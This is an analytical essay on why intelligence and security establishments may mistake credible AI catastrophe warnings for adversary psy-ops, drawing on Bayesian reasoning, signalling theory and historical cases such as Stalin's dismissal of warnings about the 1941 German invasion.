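# Why national security establishments may dismiss credible AI catastrophe warnings as adversary influence operations

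## What counts as dismissing a warning as an enemy influence operation

A national security establishment comprises a state's intelligence, defence and security agencies and the officials and leaders who act on their advice. Its staff have to notice true warnings and catch false ones that an adversary has planted. If they are too quick to suspect a plant, they will dismiss true warnings. The concern is that they will do this with AI catastrophe warnings, which are claims, meant to prompt action, that AI may cause mass death, loss of human control or damage on that scale. This concern became practical in 2026. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) describes prominent Americans and Chinese commentators accusing each other's countries of being behind calls for AI safety, often using the word "psy-op" (psychological operation).

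Officials dismiss a warning as an enemy influence operation when they decline to act on it or look further because they have adopted a deception hypothesis, the belief that an adversary made or planted the warning to cause a harmful reaction. Analysts who study a warning and put it aside because the evidence is weak have not dismissed it in this sense. Nor have analysts who look into the sender's foreign ties while they continue to study what the sender said. A rough test is to imagine the same words and evidence coming from a source the agency trusts. If officials would then have acted, or at least looked further, suspicion of the source made the difference.

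### How a warning passes through an agency

CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, defines warning as "clear, convincing, accurate, and timely notification of policymakers" about a threatening development. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, also wrote that a warning must convince. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), she says that a warning only the analyst believes is useless, and that the decision-maker must know he has been warned and trust those who warn him enough to act. Warning uptake is the path by which people receive a warning, believe it, pass it to someone with power and act on it. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor 2024), a study of warning in the US intelligence agencies, reports that the CIA calls this path a "fragile chain" that can break at any link.

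A warning's path starts with collection, when an agency picks up an intercepted message, a photograph, an agent's report or a newspaper article. Grabo writes that in a crisis, reports pour in from new sources of unknown reliability, including foreign governments, helpful citizens, cranks and the enemy's disinformation services. A collector who believes a source is an enemy agent may never ask the follow-up question that would test the report.

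Officers then assess source credibility, which is how far they trust the source to know the truth and report it honestly. A source can lose credibility without lying. Early in the Second World War, the deputy to Germany's military intelligence chief told the Dutch attaché in Berlin about planned attacks in the west. Hitler kept postponing them, often at the last minute, so warnings that were valid when given looked false afterwards, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack that came on 10 May 1940.

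Some suspicion is proper at this stage, because vetting officers also have to watch for what Grabo calls false confirmation, where several apparently independent sources are repeating one original report. They are right to discount some agreement between sources for this reason, but an officer who discounts too much will read every new confirmation as part of the same plot.

Next, analysts compare the report with the other information they have. In the standard vocabulary, which comes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, a signal is information that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information around it. Her *Pearl Harbor* (1962) found that some relevant signals of the 1941 Japanese attack got lost among others that pointed to a Japanese move southward or into Siberia. Analysts also fall into mirror-imaging, which is assuming that another party reasons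 and acts as they would in its place. The head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973 expected Egypt to fight as Israel would, by first seizing control of the air. Egypt's air force could not do that, so he could not conceive that Egypt would start a war.

Analysts may suspect deception even when nobody doubts any particular source. Grabo notes that abundant confirming evidence may itself make them sceptical, because they reason that an enemy planning a surprise would not be so obvious.

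Briefings contain less detail than the analysis behind them, because analysts under time pressure summarise and select. Senior readers know less about the particulars than the desk analyst does, so they rely more on what they already think, and Grabo suspects that this leaves them more open to deception. It also makes it easy for them to dismiss a warning. In the introduction to her later book, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), Grabo recalls a meeting at which someone pointed out that analysts had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's entry into the war. A newcomer replied that since "no one believed you", they couldn't have done a very good job.

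Finally, a leader decides whether to act on the warning. Acting costs money, alarms the public and may provoke the attack the leader hoped to avoid. Leaders are especially tempted to suspect deception at this stage, because an adversary would plant a warning to provoke a damaging mistake. Soviet leaders suspected this of warnings about the German attack of 1941. A leader may also remain unpersuaded without suspecting deception. Proctor quotes a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

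AI catastrophe warnings fit this path badly. Proctor borrows a distinction between "inside-up" persuasion, by people within the government, and "outside-in" persuasion, by people outside it. Many of the prominent AI warnings have been outside-in, from researchers and from employees of AI companies. These people have no standing with the vetting officer and no desk analyst to argue for them.

AI catastrophe is also an unfamiliar subject for warning analysts. Grabo restricts "warning intelligence" largely to military action by hostile states and to conflicts that might draw such states in, and the field usually defines a threat as capability plus hostile intent. An AI system that escapes control may involve no hostile state. The CIA training aid has a closer category, "system shock", in which a complex system fails abruptly without any one actor having planned it. But an analyst trained to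 find hostile intent will not find a foreign government's intent in an accident, and it seems plausible that the analyst would then look for it in the person giving the warning.

### Four charges that people run together

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to shift opinion or policy in another country, often with its origin hidden. American law has a close equivalent in "foreign malign influence". As Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community’s Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC)* (2023) sets out, Congress defined this as a hostile effort to influence US opinion or policy that a listed foreign country undertakes, directs or substantially supports, or that someone undertakes on its behalf. The list names Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and the centre's director may add others. Everything in the definition turns on who is behind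 the effort. Whether a foreign country happens to gain from a message does not come into it. (The centre has since shrunk: FDD's *5 Recent Instances of Foreign Malign Influence Threatening U.S. National Security* (2025) criticises its reduction and reorganisation in August 2025.)

Amplification is when an adversary spreads a message that others wrote and believe. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a recent example. OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One had produced social media comments and images claiming that building data centres was raising electricity prices for average families. The operation was covert and apparently real, but OpenAI described its target as a "legitimate debate", in which Americans were already making the argument themselves. An influence operation can therefore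 consist entirely of amplification, and catching one reveals very little about who first made the argument or whether it is right.

With these terms in hand, it is possible to pull apart four charges that critics of a warning can make:

- **Authorship:** an adversary wrote the warning or had someone plant it.
- **Amplification:** an adversary is spreading it.
- **Benefit:** an adversary gains if people believe it.
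- **Motive:** the sender has a commercial or political reason to make it.

Only the charge of authorship is a claim of deception at the source. An agency needs evidence about the warning's origins to support it, such as instructions, payments or drafts. An adversary can amplify a warning whose author is sincere. The charge of benefit is weaker still, since any warning that persuades one rival to slow down will help the other, whether or not it is true. President Trump's remark about opposition to AI and data centres, that "the only one that is happy about it is China", is on its face a charge of benefit, although he attached it to talk of a conspiracy. The charge of motive need not involve an adversary, since a company that asks for rules its competitors cannot afford to meet may be acting out of self-interest.

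Siegel notes that the Soviet-backed World Peace Council funded some Western peace groups during the Cold War. Under the American definition, substantial support from a hostile state is enough to make something foreign malign influence, even if the recipients wrote every word themselves and meant it. So an agency can correctly decide that a warning meets the statutory definition and still be wrong to conclude that it is fabricated.

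In practice, people shift between claiming that an adversary is behind a warning and claiming that the warning benefits the adversary. Siegel sums up the American accusations as claims of campaigns "backed by—or at least benefiting" the Chinese government, a phrase that covers both charges. Evidence of benefit is usually much easier to find, so people tend to treat it as evidence of authorship.

When an American executive warns about AI in a signed essay, a Chinese official can allege a hidden purpose but not a hidden author. The state-owned *Global Times*, for instance, answered one such essay by alleging a plan to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", a phrase that combines a rival state's strategy with a commercial motive. So when a rival country is openly the source, deception at the source has to mean that the sender does not believe the warning.

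### Questions for testing a case

A historical case supports the concern only if it survives some fairly strict questions.

It can be hard to establish whether a warning was true. If a government heeds a warning and the attacker calls off the attack, the warning will look false. Grabo observes that a non-event attracts no attention, and that one can rarely prove good forecasting averted a disaster.

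*Was it available in time?* Grabo distinguishes tactical warning, which comes when forces are already moving, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures. A true report that reaches a leader an hour before an attack may leave almost nothing to decide. If the countermeasure is a new law or a treaty, the warning presumably has to come months or years ahead.

Most of the confusion about what counts concerns why the receiver rejected the warning. A case counts only if the receiver suspected deception. Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) describes two other patterns. In one, the attacker disguises its intentions, as Russia did by passing off its build-up before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises. In the other, observers dismiss the signs because they assume the event won't happen, as in the Tet Offensive of 1968, before which American analysts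 had detected a Communist build-up in Vietnam. Being deceived means believing something false, whereas an agency that wrongly suspects deception rejects something true. Both can happen in the same crisis, so a historian who finds "deception" in the record still has to determine which it was. Warnings can also fail for more ordinary reasons. At Pearl Harbor, by Wohlstetter's account, bureaucracy slowed some of the signals and secrecy rules blocked others.

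Cases differ in whether a leader or an agency rejected the warning. If analysts believed it and a ruler overruled them, the case provides little evidence of how agencies treat suspect sources, and better vetting would not have helped.

Whether a warning was true, whether it came in time, and why it was rejected are separate questions. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into plain successes and failures, and a true and timely warning can easily be rejected for reasons other than suspected enemy influence. CIA's *Strategic Warning* also acknowledges that neither the agency's analysts nor their critics keep a record of warnings that worked, so most of the lessons come from failures. Historical cases can therefore show that governments sometimes mistake true warnings for enemy deception, but not how often.

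### What makes an AI warning credible before the event

Nobody can yet say whether warnings of AI catastrophe are correct, so "credible" has to mean something that a receiver can judge in advance, and it cannot mean certain. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting of military planners who spent more than ninety minutes trying to define an unambiguous warning of war, which their plans assumed they would receive. They disagreed more at the end than at the start. If officers cannot agree on what would count as unmistakable evidence of an invasion, nobody should expect agreement on what would count for an event without precedent.

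Officials can still judge whether the sender of a warning is in a position to know. An engineer who ran the tests on a model is better placed than a commentator who read about them. Officials can also judge whether someone who distrusts the sender could check the reasons. AI warnings are often hard to check because private companies hold much of the evidence. Siegel argues that the psy-op accusations are a symptom of this problem, since there is no agreed source of facts fully independent of the companies' interests.

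It also matters whether the sources are independent. Ten experts who all rely on one company's experiment amount to one source, for the reason Grabo gives in discussing false confirmation. A receiver can also look for a costly signal, an act that only a sincere sender would find worthwhile. Resigning from a well-paid job may qualify. A company's call for regulation that would also hurt its competitors is much less persuasive.

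The judgement depends on more than the sender. Proctor summarises the "Cassandra Coefficient", Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's framework for telling serious warnings from the many baseless ones. It covers the warning, the person who makes it, the decision-makers who hear it and the critics who attack it. A sound warning can fail because of its audience or because its critics are better placed.

A warning is not credible just because it is frightening. Grabo argues that warning analysts should not always present the worst case, because they would soon lose all credibility. But she also holds that some dangers call for action even at a low probability. For example, she says the US Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor had been judged even 10 per cent likely in early December 1941. By that standard, an official who thinks an AI catastrophe warning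 is probably wrong can still have good reason to act on it.

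## Why a careful agency can reject a true warning: the reasoning and its limits

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that some AI danger is real, and then receives a warning about it. How far the agency should raise its estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

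Suppose sincere experts would give this warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't, because they sometimes make mistakes. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5. The odds rise to 4.5 to 19, or a probability of about 19 per cent.

The calculation changes if an adversary sends the same warning with probability d, whether or not the danger is real, and the agency can't tell the adversary's warning from the experts'. A warning then arrives if the adversary sends one, or if the adversary doesn't and the experts do. The probability of that is d + 0.9(1 − d) if the danger is real and d + 0.2(1 − d) if it isn't. When d is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.60, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.6, and the agency's estimate rises only to 7.7 per cent. When d is 0.9, the estimate is 5.4 per cent.

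So an agency can receive a true warning, reason correctly, and end up with almost the same estimate as before. But no value of d takes the estimate below 5 per cent. If an adversary would have sent the warning whether or not it was true, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. This kind of suspicion therefore doesn't justify an official in concluding that a warning is false because the enemy would have sent it.

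The result also depends on the agency not knowing who wrote the warning. If it can establish that sincere experts wrote it and that an adversary's media only spread it, the estimate of 19 per cent stands, because the adversary would have repeated the warning whether or not it was true. An agency that mistakes amplification for authorship can therefore lose nearly all of the information in the warning.

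### What it costs to trust everyone

The agency uses its estimate of the danger's probability to decide whether to take a precaution. In the simplest case, where the precaution fully prevents the loss, the agency should take it when the probability times the loss is greater than the cost of the precaution. If the precaution costs a tenth as much as the loss, the threshold is 10 per cent. The 19 per cent estimate, which assumes no adversary, is above that threshold, but the estimates of 7.7 and 5.4 per cent for the same warning are below it.

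This is why some suspicion is right. Suppose there are 1,000 occasions, the danger is real on 50 of them, each disaster causes a loss of 100 units, and each precaution uses 10. If there is no adversary and the agency acts on every warning, it takes 235 precautions, which use 2,350 units and avoid a loss of 4,500. If there is an adversary and d is 0.9, warnings arrive on about 924 occasions. An agency that still acts on all of them uses about 9,235 units to avoid a loss of 4,950, and would have done better to ignore every warning. An adversary who noticed that the agency acted on every warning would also have a reason to send more.

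Even the most expert analysts may on occasion be as vulnerable to deception as novices, according to Grabo, whom Bruce (2020) quotes in a history of American intelligence work against foreign deception. A source's good record doesn't prove that its next report is true, either. Axelrod (1979) modelled when a rational state should use a means of surprise, such as a double agent, given that using it risks exposing it. The state may do better to save it for a more important event, so years of accurate reports on small matters are weak evidence that a report on an important one is true. Wirtz's *Theory of Surprise* mentions the "Ultra syndrome", an excessive reliance on a secret source that has proved useful before. In the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, to make its other double agents look more genuine, but the Germans went on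 trusting the agent, however blatant the agent's behaviour.

### When a warning is evidence of safety

Suspicion usually does no more than return the agency to its initial estimate of the danger, but in one case it can push the estimate lower. Suppose the adversary wants its rival to walk into the danger, so it sends the warning only when there is no danger. If the danger is real, the agency hears only from the experts, with probability 0.9. If it isn't, and the adversary then sends the warning with probability e, the agency hears a warning with probability 0.2 + 0.8e. The warning counts as evidence of safety only if that exceeds 0.9, which requires e to be above 87.5 per cent. Even if e is 100 per cent, the agency's estimate falls only from 5 per cent to 4.5.

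The fall is small because the experts keep speaking whatever the adversary does. In espionage, a single agent inside a foreign ministry is either loyal or under enemy control, and if the enemy has control, the agency has no sincere source left on that channel. If a controlled agent always warns when there is no danger and never warns when there is, a warning counts as evidence of safety once the agency puts the chance of enemy control above about 41 per cent. At 90 per cent, its estimate of the danger falls to about 0.5 per cent. Treating a warning as evidence of safety can therefore make sense for officers who run agents, and they may carry the habit over to public warnings. It fits badly there because many people give AI warnings openly, and no foreign government can silence them all.

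The perverse pattern also doesn't fit most AI disasters well, because the adversary would have to know better than the agency whether the danger was real, and want the disaster to happen. An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone make a pathogen, might harm the adversary's country too. A state that expected this would have reason to warn more often when the danger was real. If it sent the warning half the time when the danger was real and a quarter of the time when it was not, the agency's estimate should rise to about 11 per cent. A rival that only wants the other side to slow down gains from the warning whether or not the danger is real, which is the symmetrical case again. The perverse pattern remains possible if the failure would be confined to one country, for instance in its military systems, or if the adversary's government is convinced that its own AI is under control.

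Even without an adversary, a warning can also make an agency less likely to believe in a danger if it comes with weak evidence when strong evidence should have been easy to get. Suppose that company engineers who had found a real danger would release their test logs 80 per cent of the time and offer only an anecdote 15 per cent of the time. If there were no danger, they would have convincing logs 1 per cent of the time and only an anecdote 30 per cent of the time. An anecdote alone is then half as likely if the danger is real, so it should cut the agency's estimate of the probability of danger from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. Psychologists had found that weak evidence for a claim can make people less convinced of it, and had explained this as an error. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) identifies conditions under which this response is sound. In its model,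 more weak results suggest that more people have been looking, and if the claim were true, their searches should have produced strong results as well.

Outside AI researchers often have only weak evidence because the companies hold the rest, so the lack of stronger evidence is little reason to doubt their warnings. It is a better reason for doubt when the person giving the warning runs the company and would have access to that evidence.

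### What a biased sender can still convey

Many people who warn the government fall between the sincere and hostile senders considered so far. They know more than the government and aren't trying to harm it, but they would like it to do more than it otherwise would. Economists study this situation as "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't verify.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model. A better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both, but the two don't want quite the same action. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possible states of the world into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in.

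Suppose a danger has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants to match its response to the severity, while a researcher wants a response 0.1 stronger. If the government believed exact figures, the researcher would add 0.1 to each, the government would learn to subtract it, and the figures would stop being informative. The researcher can still credibly send two coarse messages, "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The government responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the researcher would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the researcher gains nothing by lying about which range the danger falls in. If the researcher's bias grows to 0.25 or more, the government can learn nothing from the researcher's messages.

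When a speaker has a known motive, the listener therefore has reason to rely only on the rough content of the message. If an executive who would profit from regulation puts the chance of catastrophe at 17 per cent, the government shouldn't read much into the exact figure. It may still learn that the executive thinks the risk is serious, provided the executive's interests and its own aren't too far apart.

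Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) show that if sender and receiver want the same thing, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are directly opposed, so that whatever one gains the other loses, the sender's messages carry no useful information. The economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out this contrast in 1960. Two rival states have opposed interests when they compete for a technological lead, but they share an interest in avoiding an accident that would harm both. An agency that treats the whole relationship as zero-sum will reject messages that even a rival has reason to send honestly.

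An agency that expects uninformative warnings can also cause them. If officials ignore every warning from a group, its members gain nothing by being careful about which warnings they give, and the officials' low opinion of them may become accurate.

All this assumes that nobody can check the message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of theory in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. Most real warnings fall between these extremes, and any part that the agency can check for itself is no longer cheap talk.

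### Copies, and agreement that is too perfect

Several weak sources can together make a strong case, but only if they are independent. With no adversary, three independent expert warnings would each multiply the odds by 4.5 and raise the agency's estimate from 5 per cent to 83. If the second and third experts are only repeating the first, their warnings are as likely to follow when the first is mistaken as when it is right. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, and the estimate stays at the 19 per cent it reached after the first warning. This calculation illustrates Grabo's concern about false confirmation. Repetition doesn't weaken the original evidence, however, so an analyst who traces forty articles back to one laboratory result shouldn't discard that result because the repetition looked like a campaign.

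Agreement can even be a reason for doubt when it is too complete. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show this with police line-ups. Drawing on experiments with staged crimes, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They then add a small chance that the police have botched the line-up, in which case 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially 50 per cent likely to be guilty and there is a 1 per cent chance of a botched line-up, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 per cent certainty. Even if the police botch only one line-up in 10,000, ten witnesses in agreement are weaker evidence than three. Honest witnesses make mistakes so often that a long run of unanimous identifications suggests the line-up was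 botched.

Gunn and colleagues find a similar intuition in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin condemned him. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges. In the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely better than chance.

The same calculation works for the AI warning. In this example, the agency starts with a 5 per cent estimate that the danger is real. Each expert independently warns 90 per cent of the time if it is real and 20 per cent if it isn't, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a hidden common cause, such as foreign orchestration or one faulty experiment, makes all of them warn regardless. Five warnings from five experts raise the estimate to about 75 per cent. Twenty from twenty raise it only to about 41 per cent, and fifty from fifty to about 7 per cent. Even if the danger were real, about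 five of the fifty experts would be expected not to warn, so unanimity suggests the common cause.

Here too the estimate falls back towards its starting point, but not below it. In the line-up model, it would settle elsewhere only if line-ups were botched more often for innocent suspects than for guilty ones, or the reverse. The effect also requires unanimity. If even one of the fifty dissented, that would rule out a cause that makes everyone warn, and the other 49 warnings would count as strong evidence again. AI researchers disagree openly about catastrophe, so an agency would be wrong to reject their warnings as suspiciously uniform.

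A receiver has another reason to distrust extreme signals when the sender is strategic. *Too Good To Be True* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) models an employer deciding whether to keep an employee who can tamper with the noise in the employer's information. The employer does best to keep the employee only if the signal falls in a middle range, treating very good results with as much suspicion as very bad ones. The model is about judging a person rather than a claim, but it suggests why spectacular evidence from an interested party might persuade an official less than moderate evidence would.

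### Why alertness to deception favours existing beliefs

Analysts don't do these calculations, and they depart from them in fairly predictable ways. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, applied findings from experimental psychology to intelligence work. One finding is that people handle unreliable evidence badly. They decide whether a source is reliable, then either treat its information as certain or ignore it altogether.

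Rejecting a single suspect report does little harm, since it leaves the analyst's estimate at 5 per cent when it should be 7.7. The harm grows when there are several. Suppose four warnings rest on unrelated evidence, and each has an even chance that an adversary would have sent it anyway. As long as the adversary's decisions about them are also unrelated, the four together should raise the estimate to about 25 per cent, but an analyst who rejects each one in turn will still put it at 5.

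Heuer's main argument is that when an agency tells its analysts to be more alert to deception, they can become more likely to reject true reports. Up to a point the alertness helps, because they may notice something they had overlooked. Often, though, it just makes them more sceptical of all the evidence, and the less they trust the evidence, the more they rely on their preconceptions. If there is a real deception designed to fit those preconceptions, the alert analyst will probably reject the true reports that don't fit. An official who already thinks of AI as an ordinary industry would be quick to suspect that an alarm was planted, but might not notice a planted reassurance.

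Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner faces a version of this problem. Suppose an adversary has an even chance of sending a warning. Once the warning arrives, an agency that had put the danger at 5 per cent should conclude that there is an 81 per cent chance that the adversary sent one. An agency that had put the danger at 50 per cent should conclude that the chance is 65 per cent. Both agencies have the same information about the adversary, and their conclusions differ only because they already disagreed about the danger. So when sceptics of AI risk are more confident than others that an adversary is behind a warning, their extra confidence may come entirely from their scepticism rather than from evidence about the adversary.

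Deception is also an attractive explanation. Heuer notes that it makes accidents and blunders look like an orderly plan, that colleagues often treat detecting it as a sign of penetrating analysis, and that past deceptions are easier to remember than cases where there was none. Analysts can make almost any evidence fit deception, so once they assume it, the idea is "almost immune to disconfirmation". Heuer's example is the CIA's long difficulty in deciding whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine. An analyst who believes the enemy could have produced any report has set the likelihood ratio for every report close to 1.

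Heuer supports the argument with Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where someone attempted it. In ten cases, detailed military plans had reached the enemy before an attack. The victims believed all five sets of fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. One correct judgement in ten is much worse than guessing, as one would expect if deceivers write their plans to match what the victim already believes. But ten cases are very few, and because Whaley selected cases of surprise or deception, a government that recognised a captured plan as genuine and prepared for the attack would be less likely to appear in his list. The count makes it credible that suspicion can fall on the wrong reports, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

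An agency can be alert to deception without doubting everything. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models a predator that approaches its prey under cover of a forest's natural noise. The noise in a safe forest is random, but a predator adds to it, and the sign of deception is that streaks of noise become more and more likely to continue. The prey can therefore listen for that pattern without distrusting its ears in general. The predator in this model is hiding the danger itself, so evidence of deception should make the prey more alarmed. An official who suspects a rival of deception about AI might equally ask whether the rival is concealing a danger.

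A warning can fail even when nobody is suspicious of it. Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, concluded that more information does not necessarily prevent surprise. He summed up this pessimism in a set of paradoxes, the best known of which, called "Handel's risk paradox" by Wirtz, holds that "the greater the risk, the less likely it seems". A strong state sees a weak opponent's bold plan as suicidal and takes no precautions against it, which makes the plan less risky. Wirtz points out that Handel never fully explained the causal links, and suggests that the weaker side thinks about what it could do if nobody resisted, while the stronger side pictures a fight, which it would win. In September 1962, for example, the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba because it would be too risky.

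In Bayesian terms, Handel's paradox is about the starting estimate. An agency that gives an event a 0.5 per cent chance, and then hears the expert warning with no adversary to worry about, should raise its estimate to only 2.2 per cent. Something like this happened before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Wirtz (2024) writes in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* that Israeli officials in a sense accepted the reports of planning and training, but judged that Hamas lacked the ability to carry out the plan.

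Only part of the paradox applies to AI. An unprecedented catastrophe will seem far-fetched, and officials who find it far-fetched will not take precautions against it. But an accident has no planner who chooses a bold course because the victim will find it incredible.

### What an independent test changes

An agency that can't decide whether to trust a source can look for evidence the source doesn't control. Suppose it runs its own test, which gives an alarming result 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 8 per cent of the time when it isn't. The table shows the agency's estimate before and after an alarming result, starting from the same 5 per cent.

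| How the agency treats the warning | Estimate after the warning | Estimate after the positive test |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary (d = 0) | 19% | 70% |
| Adversary sends it half the time (d = 0.5) | 7.7% | 45% |
| Adversary nearly always sends it (d = 0.9) | 5.4% | 36% |
| Agency ignores the warning | 5% | 34% |

With a threshold of 10 per cent, the two suspect warnings fall short before the test, and every row is above the threshold afterwards. In the lower rows, nearly all of the increase comes from the test, so the agency ends up above 30 per cent however cynical it is about the sender.

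The right decision changes with the threshold. If the precaution costs a fiftieth of the loss, the threshold is 2 per cent, so the agency should have acted on its original estimate of 5 per cent, before any warning. If the precaution costs half as much as the disaster, only a trusted warning together with a positive test justifies acting. Handel favoured a low threshold for military surprise, arguing that when in doubt it is safer to mobilise, even at very high cost, especially for a vulnerable state like Israel. Heuer, discussing a similar proposal to give more weight to signs of an attack, replied that it would produce more false alarms, which have their own costs. His objection is stronger for an expensive precaution, such as halting a major industry.

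Testing a warning usually takes few resources. In the earlier example, where the loss is 100 units and the precaution costs 10, an estimate of 5.4 per cent is too low to justify the precaution on the warning alone. But a test is worth up to about 3.1 units to the agency, because a positive result would justify the precaution and a negative one would lower the estimate to about 1.2 per cent. If the agency had ignored the warning completely, the test would still be worth 2.8 units. Suspicion of the source can therefore justify holding off on the precaution, but it weakens the case for testing only slightly.

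The test has to be independent, though. If the agency relies on the company's own results, or on results an adversary could have tampered with, its doubts about the source apply to those results too. An independent test also requires access to the AI system and people who know what to look for. An agency with neither may have little to go on except its opinion of the person giving the warning, although a sacrifice by that person can help somewhat when no test is available.

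## True warnings that governments took for enemy deception

In the spring of 1941, Joseph Stalin had evidence of a coming German attack that did not depend on trusting the people who warned him. German aircraft were flying reconnaissance deep into Soviet airspace, German scouts were crossing the border, and a huge army was gathering on the other side. He kept dismissing reports of an attack as disinformation or provocation until the morning it began.

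His mistake is the most famous example of a government taking a true warning for an enemy trick. Three later cases look similar: the CIA's treatment of a Soviet volunteer in 1977, the American reading of Soviet fears in 1984, and Russia's response to an American terrorism warning in 2024. As examples of a true warning that failed because officials distrusted its source, some are much better than others.

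### Stalin and the German attack of June 1941

Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion. Historians usually quote a count of 84 from Barton Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973). Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, gives 87 "by one count". The total depends on decisions such as whether two reports from one spy count as one warning or two, and Steury thinks Murphy accepts some items too readily. For instance, German troop movements in July 1940 may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

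The variety of the warnings matters more than their number. They came from foreign leaders, Soviet embassies, border units, and Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo. The Presidential Library in Russia lists a coded telegram sent from Sofia to Red Army intelligence on 20 June 1941, two days before Germany invaded, with a warning that fighting might start on the 21st or 22nd.

On 20 March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Stalin a summary of what his officers had heard. It outlined Germany's plan to invade the Soviet Union fairly accurately, with three army groups advancing towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, and a starting date between 15 May and 15 June. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most likely attack only after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it. He advised treating talk of war that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps even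 German, intelligence.

It's hard to know whether Golikov believed this. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and Stalin dismissed him in July 1940. Proskurov was shot in October 1941. Golikov, who by Steury's account suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin, prospered. HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book also says he did whatever he could to reinforce Stalin's views. Golikov therefore had a strong reason to find enemy deception wherever Stalin expected it.

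Winston Churchill's warning reached Moscow a month after Golikov's report. Churchill wrote it on 3 April, but the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, held it back until the 19th because he thought a short, fragmentary note would weaken the fuller warnings he had already given. The message described German orders to move three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland. The Germans reversed those orders when a coup in Belgrade upset their plans for Yugoslavia. Churchill learned of the orders from decrypted German signals, but to protect that source he attributed the information to "a trusted agent". Stalin therefore couldn't tell that it came from decrypts, the one fact that might have shown him how good it was.

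Stalin had sound reasons for doubting Churchill's motives. Britain had been fighting without a great-power ally since the fall of France, and a war between Germany and the Soviet Union would have helped it greatly. According to War History Online, Churchill first tried to warn Stalin about Hitler in 1940, based on the strategic balance in Europe and without evidence of a planned invasion. So Stalin could correctly infer that Churchill would have warned him whether or not an attack was coming. The day before delivering Churchill's message, Cripps had also given the Soviet government a memorandum suggesting that a long war might tempt Britain to make a separate peace with Germany. When Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party, flew to Scotland on 10 May, Soviet leaders suspected that the two countries were discussing such a deal.

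All this justified Stalin in giving Churchill's prediction little weight, but not in treating the attack as less likely because Churchill had predicted it. It also had no bearing on reports that the British couldn't have written. The clearest example is a report that Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, sent Stalin on 17 June. An agent in the German air ministry had reported that preparations for the attack were complete and that it could come at any time. Stalin wrote on the report, in obscene terms, that Merkulov could send his "source" to his mother, and called the man a "disinformer". The agent was Harro Schulze-Boysen, a German officer who opposed the Nazis. The Gestapo caught him the next year, and the regime executed him.

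#### How one imagined plot discredits many reports

A simple calculation shows how much Stalin's belief in a single conspiracy could weaken the warnings he received. Suppose he started with a 5 per cent estimate that Germany would attack, and that a genuine source would warn of an attack 90 per cent of the time if one was coming and 20 per cent of the time if not. Ten warnings arrive, each with an even chance of being an enemy plant that would have been sent whether or not an attack was coming. If the chance that each warning is a plant is independent of the others, the ten together should raise his estimate to about 84 per cent. If there is instead an even chance that one plot lies behind all ten, they should raise it only to about 6.6 per cent.

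The second assumption suits anyone who doesn't want to believe the reports, but it requires an extraordinarily far-reaching plot. British intelligence would have had to control Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo, and it could hardly have arranged for German aircraft to fly over Soviet territory. Steury describes how Stalin's belief grew anyway, since once he was convinced of a conspiracy, he took any ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive as confirmation of how large it was. Politburo member Anastas Mikoyan recalled that when word came of a warning from the German ambassador himself, Stalin remarked that disinformation had now reached ambassadorial level.

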